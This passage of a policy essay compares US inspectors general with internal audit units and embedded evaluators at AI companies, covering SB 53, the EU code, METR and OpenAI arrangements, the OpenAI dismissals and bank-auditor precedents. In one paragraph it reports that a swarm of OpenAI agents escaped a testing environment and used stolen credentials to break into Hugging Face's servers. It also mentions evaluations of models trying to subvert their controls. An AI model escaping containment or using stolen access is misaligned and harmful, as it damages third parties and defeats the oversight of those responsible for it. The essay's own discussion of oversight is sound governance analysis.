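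Congress has had more success with limits on who can replace an IG. In May 2020 Trump replaced the acting Transportation Department IG with Howard Elliott, who also headed the department's pipeline safety agency and so became responsible for auditing a department he helped run. Under the 2022 law, the IG's deputy normally takes over when the post falls vacant. A president who prefers someone else must choose another IG or a senior official who was already working in an IG's office, and must explain the choice to Congress. Goldsmith considers these limits constitutional and finds that the administration has mostly obeyed them, although it insists that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove officers. The law did not keep Rocque in her post, but it prevented Trump from replacing her with one of McMahon's advisers.

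The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action* makes a broader argument for this approach. Even where Congress cannot forbid a dismissal, it can make one more difficult politically by demanding reasons and making a loyal successor harder to install. But its members must be willing to use these tools, and a Senate that readily confirms the president's allies makes dismissals easier again.

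Other proposals are more modest. Allison Lerner, a former IG of the National Science Foundation, joined other former leaders of CIGIE on a panel in September 2026. Newhouse reports that she wants Congress to give the council its own appropriation. OMB would then have less opportunity to cut off the council's money, although it could still try to withhold the appropriation.

Laguarda wants IGs to adopt guidelines on when they may work with their agencies, and wants Congress to amend the Act if necessary. He points out that the Act never defines independence, so each IG decides what it means. His 2021 proposal has become more pressing because some of Trump's IGs now publicise their part in the administration's "war on fraud". A clear rule would let IGs investigate fraud in federal programmes while keeping them out of joint campaigns with the officials they audit.

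Eichenthal and colleagues also want IGs to do more to inform the public, because the bipartisan support IGs once had in Congress has collapsed. Public support could make dismissing an IG more politically damaging for a president. But an IG who seeks attention will find it harder to answer accusations of partisanship, and a popular report does not legally protect the IG who wrote it.

Of the three remedies, keeping two principals has the fewest drawbacks, because IGs would keep their access to agencies and Congress would keep an independent source of information. But this arrangement cannot protect an IG when the president and the congressional majority both want a less outspoken one. The most direct response to Trump's recent appointments is a Senate bill from Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, to bar political appointees like Mason from becoming IGs. Good Morning America names only Democrats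 as co-sponsors, and Republicans control the Senate.

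## Whom audit units in AI companies answer to

Auditors inside a company normally have no duty to outsiders comparable to an inspector general's duty to inform Congress. AI companies do give safety information to regulators and independent evaluators, but the duty to provide it belongs to the company rather than to its auditors.

### What internal audit is

In corporate governance, "internal audit" means a unit that examines whether a company's risk management, controls and governance work. The unit is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term in this sense, though people sometimes apply it to any check by a company's own staff.

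Many companies organise this work under the Three Lines Model. At an AI company, the first line would be the teams that build and release models, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second would be the safety, security and compliance staff who help those teams and challenge their decisions. The third is the internal auditors, who take no part in building or approving models and tell the board whether everyone else's checks work.

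The head of internal audit commonly has two reporting lines. The board approves the audit plan and receives the findings, while a senior executive handles everyday matters such as expenses and office space. This is a little like an IG's position, except that both lines end inside the company. Unlike an agency head, directors can keep a damaging audit to themselves unless a law requires disclosure. The board also has more control over what its auditors examine than an agency head has over what an IG examines.

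The protection the board offers depends on who sits on it. OpenAI has two boards, one for the company and one for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. An auditor who took a complaint from the company's board to the Foundation's would be taking it to mostly the same people.

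### Schuett's proposal

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued in 2023 that every frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, should have an internal audit unit. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly and go undetected, and harm may be hard to prevent once the model is in use. Schuett also thought these developers did not seem to follow the best practices in risk governance that other industries had worked out.

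He expected that an audit unit could find risk management practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Directors most need that accurate picture when managers have reasons to reassure them, for instance shortly before a major release.

Schuett also warned that senior management can capture internal audit. A captured unit might be worse than none, because the board would be reassured by reports that management had shaped. He added that audits slow the company down and that their value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practices.

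The studies Schuett cites associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher profits, but this may be because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors. Preventing fraud is also a much more familiar task than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Schuett himself calls internal audit an obvious first step that might not be sufficient.

### How such a unit might work

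Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, turned the proposal into four practical choices.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models, the systems around them, or the company's governance | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest |
| Staffing | Employees, an outside firm, or a mixture | Employees pose less of a security risk, while an outside firm may be more independent |
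| Frequency | Yearly, half-yearly or quarterly, on demand, or continuous | Frequent audits stay relevant but take up the time of development and safety teams |
| Access | From policies and organisation charts to staff interviews, logs and code | Technical access improves the audit but makes a leak more likely |

A model audit might test whether a safeguard blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. A systems audit might check whether the company would notice someone copying an unreleased model. A governance audit might ask whether an executive can override a decision to delay a release, and who would find out. Gomez and colleagues consider governance audits the cheapest and least disruptive of the three, and the results of these audits stay valid longest. Management also has the most reason to resist them, because they examine its own decisions.

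Any yearly audit will have difficulty keeping up with model releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three might come out between one audit and the next. They suggest auditing different subjects on different schedules.

Under one proposal, the company would preferably employ a chief audit executive who can bring in outside specialists. The company could give those specialists different levels of access, let them see sensitive material only in a secure room, or limit how long they could use it. These measures protect trade secrets, but they also let managers influence what an auditor sees. At the Justice Department, a similar practice of reviewing material before releasing it to the inspector general led to a dispute that Congress had to settle.

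Gomez and colleagues do not name a leading AI company that already has a unit of this kind. In December 2025 they found little evidence that assurance at these companies covered governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. Most assurance consisted of security certificates and outside tests of particular models. A company may have had such a unit without publicising it, or may have created one since. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Alphabet and Meta probably have conventional auditors, but a unit that checks accounts and purchasing does not necessarily examine AI safety.

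A safety team is not a substitute for an audit unit, because it helps make the decisions an auditor would review. It may also be easy to close. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned, and that the company disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months. OpenAI had chosen to create these teams, as the Agriculture Department had chosen to create its first IG, and could also choose to end them.

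### What companies owe to outside bodies

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises them. Many of these companies have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Signatories agree to give the office their safety frameworks and a report on each model the code covers.

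The code's eighth commitment is its closest equivalent to internal audit. A signatory must make someone responsible for assessing whether it handles the most serious risks adequately, and the results must go to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues point out that this obligation falls on the signatory, which can decide who does the work. The assessor therefore reports to the board, and the company reports to the AI Office.

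California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also places its duties on companies. As enacted in 2025, it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

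| Recipient | What it receives | Who must provide it | Direct duty of an audit unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Incident reports and, from signatories of the code, safety frameworks and model reports | The company | None |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and, from the largest developers, summaries of risk assessments | The company | None |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever access they have negotiated | The company, by agreement | None |

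If an audit unit discovered that an executive had released a model before staff finished testing it for dangerous abilities, it would tell the board's audit committee. The company would not have to report the lapse to California as an incident, because unfinished testing is not in itself a critical safety incident. The company's report to the AI Office should describe the testing, but managers would prepare that report. An outside evaluator would learn of the lapse only if its agreement covered the relevant records.

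SB 53 might give the auditors another option, which is to report to the state's attorney general. If the company had promised the test in its published framework, skipping it could break the law. The Act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation this way, and it would probably cover these auditors. But unlike an IG, they would not be required to report.

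### Evaluators by agreement

In September 2026 Anthropic promised stronger independent assessment of its models and safety practices. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wanted evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it did and said they should hold no equity in the company.

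METR sent six people, and Anthropic could not veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) on the French technology site Clubic. But the company could remove information that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers.

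METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that material was removed, but they cannot judge the evidence for themselves. Agency heads have no general power to redact an IG's reports to Congress.

The arrangement did not stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models under review were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

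METR would count as an internal auditor under one definition that Schuett mentions, because it works under an agreement with the company it examines, though it does not describe itself as an auditor. Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably decline to renew the agreement, whereas Congress does not need an agency's invitation to receive an inspector general's report.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

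The closest recorded conflict between loyalty to an AI company and openness with an outside body involved three OpenAI researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story of 9 October, reports that OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", and that they accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

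The dispute arose after OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access to the company.

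The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each also gave a separate account on social media.

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR; he got no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
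| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared the company's intellectual property, removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

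The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board too, but wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them. They feared the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors could see.

OpenAI said publicly that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three had broken its policies more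 than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This suggests that their work with the evaluator was at least part of the complaint. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the recommendations in the letter. METR declined to comment to NPR.

OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the matter. It may have good reasons, since the details could reveal the information it wanted to protect, but Korbak, Balesni and Wang cannot rebut accusations they have not seen. Their own accounts are also incomplete, and all three have reputations to defend. The accounts describe different accusations. Korbak says the reason OpenAI gave him was his contact with METR, Balesni describes a broader complaint about outside organisations, and Wang's case concerned an email inbox.

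In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals show the danger of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, but the argument does not depend entirely on who is right about the facts. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, its silence leaves other employees unsure what they may tell an evaluator, and the three said that colleagues had become afraid to speak.

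The three were safety researchers, not members of an audit unit. Korbak dealt with METR as part of his research job, without an auditor's independent access to the board. It is unclear whether SB 53 would have helped him, because it protects certain reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, and METR is a private organisation. An employee who talks to an evaluator on the company's behalf relies on the company to decide how much to say, and Korbak says the rules were still being written while he was doing this work.

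### What OpenAI offered evaluators afterwards

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot projects with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these projects differ considerably.

| Evaluator | Task | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
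| Apollo Research | Investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Six people for four months; OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, without payment; may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

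Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete version. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee. This means directors do not have to rely on management's summary of the findings. The public and regulators have no right to the full findings under these terms.

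Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the programme's four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. The company replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

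The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House Accord, but not Altman's promise. That seems right, and it means that the three researchers were wrong to fear an immediate end to the work with METR but had better grounds for worrying about access. The narrower terms do not show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers, since a company worried about leaks might have imposed the same limits anyway.

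Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. One limit is that Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches the evaluators, they must inform the company before having a substantive conversation. An IG can hear an unprompted warning without telling the agency head who gave it, but an unapproved OpenAI employee would have to accept that the company might learn of the approach before the evaluators heard the details.

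## What inspectors general suggest for AI audit units with two masters

An AI company could make its internal auditors answer to an outside body as well as to management. They would then be in much the same position as inspectors general and could face some of the same problems, though the differences between a company and a government agency limit the comparison.

### Matching the parts

| Inspector general | AI audit unit | Main difference |
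|---|---|---|
| Agency head | Company management | A board of directors can overrule a company's managers |
| Congress | A regulator or an independent evaluator | Neither can pass laws, and an evaluator cannot impose penalties |
| General supervision, which does not normally extend to stopping an audit | The chief executive's authority | The chief executive can stop an audit unless the board or a contract forbids it |
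| Semiannual reports and seven-day letters | Reports to the outside body | Current AI rules put reporting duties on the company, not its auditors |
| Congressional hearings | Enforcement, lawsuits and press coverage | A company can lose money as well as its reputation |

The biggest gap between IGs and AI audit units is legal. A statute backs every IG request for records, though the FBI still found grounds to withhold some until Congress tightened the wording in 2016. An audit unit has only the rights that the company grants it in a charter or agrees to in a contract with the outside body. Directors can amend a charter at their next meeting. A contract is harder to change, but a company is unlikely to renew it with an evaluator who sues to enforce it.

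An AI company's audits could also help its competitors by revealing details of its training methods, and anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could run it without its safeguards. Managers therefore have good reasons to ask for redactions, and they could easily use redactions to hide embarrassing findings too. An audit unit could still report to outsiders, as the intelligence agencies' IGs report to Congress about very dangerous secrets. But the committees that receive those reports have secure rooms and staff with security clearances, and an outside body for AI might have to acquire both from scratch.

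Audit reports may also become evidence against the company. A customer or investor who sues can demand the auditors' files. In most American courts, a company that voluntarily gives a regulator a legally privileged document can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. Congress has made an exception for banks that share such documents with their supervisors. An AI company would probably want similar protection before letting its auditors share everything with outsiders.

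A regulator usually has less to gain than a member of Congress from embarrassing a political opponent. But the president can now dismiss the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and California's attorney general, who may receive whistleblowers' reports under SB 53, is an elected politician. An audit of a company whose executives had funded one party's campaigns could easily become a partisan dispute like the IRS affair.

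### Private watchdogs that already have two masters

Three kinds of private watchdog examine a company at its expense and report on it to someone else. Many countries require a bank's external auditors to tell its supervisor about certain problems. A settlement with prosecutors or a court order can require a company to accept a corporate monitor, an outsider who checks that it is reforming. In Britain, financial regulators can require a review by a "skilled person", usually a consulting, accounting or law firm.

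| | Bank auditors | US corporate monitors | British skilled persons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The bank | The company | The company |
| Who can dismiss them | Normally the bank's shareholders | The company, but only if prosecutors or the court agree | Whoever appointed them, though the regulator can still insist on a review |
| What goes outside | Matters listed in law and, in some countries, a full private report | Regular reports on the company's reforms | The whole report |
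| Evidence on candour | Indirect | Mostly argument | Very little |
| Evidence on quality | Lower bank risk, but also missed warnings and careless reports | Hard to judge, because most reports are secret | Published costs, which are not a measure of quality |

Bank auditing in Britain shows how such an arrangement can weaken over time. The House of Lords' *Auditors* (2011), a committee report on the audit market, traces the arrangement to the 1984 failure of Johnson Matthey Bankers, which exposed poor work by both the bank's auditors and its supervisor, the Bank of England. Auditors had worried that talking to the supervisor would breach client confidentiality. The Banking Act 1987 protected them from legal action for sharing information with the supervisor, and the two began to meet regularly.

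Meetings between bank auditors and supervisors lapsed after the Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over supervision in 1997. In 2006 the FSA did not meet the auditors of Northern Rock or HBOS, and taxpayers soon had to rescue both banks. On 11 September 2007, two days before Northern Rock asked for emergency support, its auditor, PwC, told the FSA that it was worried about the bank's survival. A House of Lords committee called the shortage of meetings a "dereliction of duty" by both auditors and regulators.

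British auditors were allowed to talk to the Financial Services Authority (FSA) and had a legal duty to report certain matters to it. In June 2010 the FSA and the Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditing, noted that the number of these reports had not risen during the financial crisis. The FSA understood that auditors were persuading their clients to notify it instead, although under the law auditors were normally expected to report directly. This may get a problem reported without a quarrel, but it also lets the client give its account first.

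The two regulators also found careless work in a separate set of auditors' reports on how firms looked after their clients' money. Some auditors had approved firms that had seriously broken the rules, some had checked the wrong chapters of the rulebook, and some had not signed or dated their reports. The regulator received these reports as required but could not rely on them.

More encouraging evidence comes from Balakrishnan, De George and colleagues (2020), in *Economic Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Reporting to Bank Supervisors*. They surveyed bank regulators in all 28 countries then in the European Union and found that 13 required auditors to report to supervisors. They followed 3,161 banks from 2009 to 2018, comparing changes at banks that became subject to such a rule with those at other banks. After the rule took effect, counterparty risk, meaning the loss a bank faces if the other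 side of a contract defaults, fell by about 6.6 per cent, and the share of loans in or near default fell by 2.3 percentage points.

Another reform might have caused these improvements. To test this, Balakrishnan and colleagues looked at Britain, where the rule covered only banks with more than £50 billion in assets, and found that risk fell only at those banks. This helps their case, but regulators also introduced other rules for the largest banks in those years.

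Lending growth and profits fell over the three years after the requirement was introduced, so banks may have become safer partly by doing less business. Audit fees rose, and supervisors carried out fewer inspections of their own. Doing fewer inspections saves money if the auditors are good, but it leaves the supervisor more exposed if they are not.

The study provides less evidence about candour. Balakrishnan and colleagues recognise that banks might confide less in auditors who report to a supervisor, but financial data cannot show what employees keep to themselves. After the change, however, banks began to record expected loan losses sooner, which would be surprising if they had started withholding information from their auditors.

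Skilled persons have a clearer reporting line to the regulator. In every review, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the FSA's successors, decides what they examine and the company pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* records 31 new reviews that year, 12 of them on financial crime. The company appointed the reviewer in 26 cases and the FCA in the other five. The 19 reviews completed that year cost an average of £2.5 million each. Only 11 firms carried out the 31 reviews, so a reviewer who wants more of this work has reason to please both the FCA and the companies. The FCA's figures do not show how frankly employees spoke or what reviewers missed.

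The main dispute over corporate monitors has been whether to publish their reports. HSBC accepted a monitor in 2012 after admitting failures in its controls against money laundering. When a customer asked a court to release one of the monitor's reports, the bank and the Justice Department objected, partly because employees might speak less freely if their words could become public. A judge ordered the release of an edited version, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. Confidentiality may well have kept HSBC's employees talking, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether monitors do good work.

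All these watchdogs come from outside the company, so their careers do not depend on a single employer. Internal auditors are in a weaker position. After the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that banks' internal auditors "lacked the status to challenge front-line staff effectively", according to Accountancy Age's *Auditors acted as “cheerleaders” for questionable bank reporting*. An internal audit unit at an AI company would need more protection than a bank's external auditor to do the same job.

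### Choices for an AI company

Auditors should have guaranteed access before they have any duty to report outside. If they depend on what managers volunteer, outside reporting gives managers a reason to volunteer less, as the toy model of an IG's findings illustrated. Gomez and colleagues point out that the strength of an auditor's conclusion depends on the evidence available. An auditor who can read a safeguard's design but not the logs can tell the outside body that the safeguard looks sensible, but not that it works. Gomez and colleagues want auditors to state such limits openly. Wider access increases the risk of leaks, which secure rooms and time limits can reduce but not remove.

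The unit also needs a fixed list of events that it must report outside, so that managers cannot treat a report as disloyalty. By his own account, Tomek Korbak had no settled rules of this kind when he dealt with METR for OpenAI. The IGs' standard for a seven-day letter leaves a lot to judgement, which may be one reason such letters are rare. Clearer triggers would be releasing a model without a required safety test, or refusing for more than ten working days to hand over records.

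The list should cover reasonable suspicions as well as proven faults. In 2024 the FCA fined PwC £15 million for not reporting its suspicion of fraud at London Capital & Finance, an investment company where a senior figure had behaved aggressively towards the auditors. PwC eventually satisfied itself that the accounts were accurate, but the FCA concluded that it should still have reported its earlier concerns, according to the law firm Linklaters' *FCA fines auditor for failing to flag fraud suspicions*. The FCA (2024) accepted that PwC was not responsible for fully investigating the suspected fraud. An audit unit under a similar rule could report a suspicion without proving it first.

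That rule would produce more false alarms, and managers may respond by shortening the list of required tests. The unit may also ignore the rule if it faces no consequences for doing so. The regulations behind the British duty date from 2001, but the FCA had never fined an audit firm before the PwC case.

Management and the outside body should get the same report, with management's comments attached, as happens with an IG's semiannual report. A single text protects the auditors from the suspicion that they told one side more. But auditors writing for a regulator, a chief executive and possibly a court at once may choose vague words. Managers can also use the comment period to delay the report. A limit of ten working days, or two where people may be in danger, would leave time to correct errors without giving the company months to prepare its defence. A report about the chief executive should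 go to the board for comment instead.

Requests from the outside body should be in writing, like the formal letters that many OIGs ask for, and go through one office. A full written record might have spared George the dispute over Issa's part in his first audit. One agency that Johnson and colleagues studied went further and signed a memorandum with its IG on authority, access and communication. An AI company could also sign one with the outside body. But people who can communicate only by formal letter may stop talking, as British bank auditors and supervisors largely did before 2007. The House of Lords committee wanted the law to require quarterly meetings, and an AI audit unit could hold them too, with written minutes.

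A company should be able to dismiss the head of the unit only after giving the outside body notice and reasons. Notice alone is weak protection, as the dismissals of IGs in January 2025 showed. A contract could strengthen it by requiring the company to keep paying the auditor until it had given proper notice. Under British financial law, an auditor who leaves a regulated firm must tell the regulator about anything connected with the departure that the regulator ought to know. That rule would suit an AI company well, because managers cannot satisfy it on the auditor's behalf. The drawback of these protections is that the company may have to keep an incompetent or careless auditor for a while. It could cut off that person's access to sensitive systems immediately, provided a deputy took over the work.

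The outside body should not be free to publish everything it receives. The House of Lords committee noticed that a bank's auditor might hesitate to express doubts in public because that could start a run on the bank. A private warning avoids this. Similarly, if an AI auditor finds a way around a model's safeguards, publishing it would tell criminals how to use it. Regulators can still share general lessons. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, reviewed auditors' written reports from 2025 and sent finance chiefs its comments by theme in a letter from Bailey, *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)*.

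Confidentiality makes it harder to hold the outside body to account. In 2006, for example, nobody outside the FSA could easily have known that it had stopped meeting auditors. The outside body could at least publish how many reports it received and how many it acted on. It could also publish a summary of each serious case once the danger had passed.

### A skipped safety test

Suppose a company has promised in its published safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The specialists who run the test are busy, so staff skip it, and an executive approves the release anyway. Ten days later an auditor finds no test result in the release file.

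Gomez and colleagues give the release of a model without a required safety sign-off as an example of what calls for an unscheduled audit. They say a quick review of this kind can take six to eight weeks, which is too long to keep quiet about a model the public is already using. The unit therefore reports the missing result at once and investigates the cause afterwards. The dates below are invented.

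| | Reports inside the company only | Reports to both | Reports to the outside body only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The unit tells the chief executive and the board | The unit sends the company and the outside body the same one-page notice | The unit tells the outside body |
| Day 2 | Staff look for the result, then arrange a test | Staff do the same, and the outside body asks when the test will finish | The outside body asks the company for an explanation |
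| Day 9 | Directors receive the test result | Directors and the outside body receive it | The company has the result, and the outside body has to ask for it |
| Week 8 | Directors read why staff skipped the test | Both read the explanation, with the executive's comments | The outside body reads it, without the executive's comments |

The best arrangement depends on what staff discover. If they find that a colleague did run the test but saved the result in the wrong folder, reporting inside the company works best, because the problem is resolved in an afternoon. If the unit reports to both, the outside body receives a correction the next day. If it reports only to the outside body, a regulator might already have opened an inquiry, and employees would have learned that their auditors reported them before asking a simple question.

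Now suppose nobody ran the test when it was due, but the model passes it on day 9. If the report stayed inside the company, the executive may conclude that skipping the test did no harm and skip it again when the next deadline is tight. An outside body that knew about the first lapse could check the next release.

The difference matters most if the model fails, because the directors must then decide whether to withdraw a product that customers already rely on. If only the company knows, they could persuade themselves that the test was too strict, or order another and wait. An outside body that had received the notice would expect a result on day 9 and ask for it. Whether that helps depends on the body's powers. A regulator might be able to order the company to restrict the model, while an evaluator could only object, or go public if its contract allowed.

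By week 8 the auditors have traced the problem to the release checklist, which treated "test scheduled" as "test passed". The executive comments that an earlier version of the model had passed and that the risk seemed small. The company can correct the checklist on its own. A regulator that received the report could also warn other companies about the mistake without naming this one.

In this case, reporting to both is slightly worse than internal reporting when the alarm is false and much better when the model is dangerous. But the example assumes the auditor could see the release file. If managers had withheld it, the auditor would not have found the missing test under any of the three arrangements.

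### The case against two masters

A doubt that an employee mentions to an auditor may end up in a regulator's file and later in a lawsuit, so the employee's safest course is to say nothing. Some agency leaders made this complaint about IGs, and HSBC and the Justice Department made much the same argument about the bank's monitor. The argument is probably stronger for AI companies, because their employees may own shares that would lose value if a damaging report came out.

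But an AI auditor can learn much of what it needs without talking to employees. A unit with guaranteed access can read test results, access logs and records of code changes without anyone's help. Employees' candour matters more when the auditor needs to know why a release went ahead, or about a risk that nobody thought to test. Some employees may also be more willing to talk if they believe that someone outside will act on what they say. The three researchers dismissed by OpenAI wanted the company to do more with outside evaluators, though their colleagues may not share that view.

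Managers can protect themselves more thoroughly than employees can. They may hold the real discussion before the meeting the auditor attends, leave the risky option out of the minutes, or have lawyers investigate a problem so they can claim legal privilege over the findings. No reporting rule can prevent all of this, but the unit can reduce it by checking decisions against records that managers do not write, such as those showing when engineers released a model. It could also insist that the company record who approved each release and what evidence that person had seen. To avoid scrutiny, managers would then have to falsify a record, which is riskier than leaving one out.

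The objection about selective use is harder to answer. Both parties took what suited them from George's audits of the IRS, and people who use an AI company's audits will have their own motives. A plaintiff's lawyer has no duty to quote the finding that the safeguards worked. A politician could describe the skipped test as proof that the company released a weapon, even after the model had passed. Attaching management's comments helps only readers who read the whole report. Keeping the report confidential prevents much of the misuse, but it also keeps the report from honest critics.

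These drawbacks seem acceptable for a short list of serious dangers, because the people outside the company who might suffer have no other dependable way to learn of them. The drawbacks seem too great for routine matters. If auditors reported every late form to a regulator, employees would soon treat them as informers, and the regulator would have trouble finding the reports that mattered.

### When a separate external auditor is better

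A company can also split the job between internal auditors, who would report to the board and keep ordinary confidences, and a separate firm or public body, which would examine the company for outsiders. Employees would then know whom they were talking to. The internal auditors would not have to serve two masters, but they should still be free to report a serious danger if the board ignored it.

An outside audit is the better choice when the question concerns the chief executive or the directors, since nobody inside the company is well placed to judge them. It is also better when the main purpose is to convince a sceptical public. Gomez and colleagues warn that outsiders may see an internal team as "marking one's own homework". A small company may have no realistic alternative, because it cannot keep a few auditors apart from the colleagues whose work they check.

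An external auditor that the company chooses and pays may still soften its findings to keep the contract, especially if it also sells the company advice. The British system for skilled persons partly solves this problem because the regulator sets the questions and can choose the reviewer, although the company still pays. Such a review costs £2.5 million on average in Britain, which a leading AI developer could afford, though perhaps not a start-up.

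External auditors are at a disadvantage when a danger develops quickly or inside the company, because they know its systems less well and may arrive months after the decision they are examining. An internal unit is more likely to notice that employees have started using an unreleased model without the promised safeguards. A company could start with an outside firm and bring the work in-house as it grew, as the British bank Monzo gradually did with its internal audit between 2018 and 2024. It would have to add the link to an outside body at the same time, or the auditors would lose their independence when they moved in-house, even though their access would improve.
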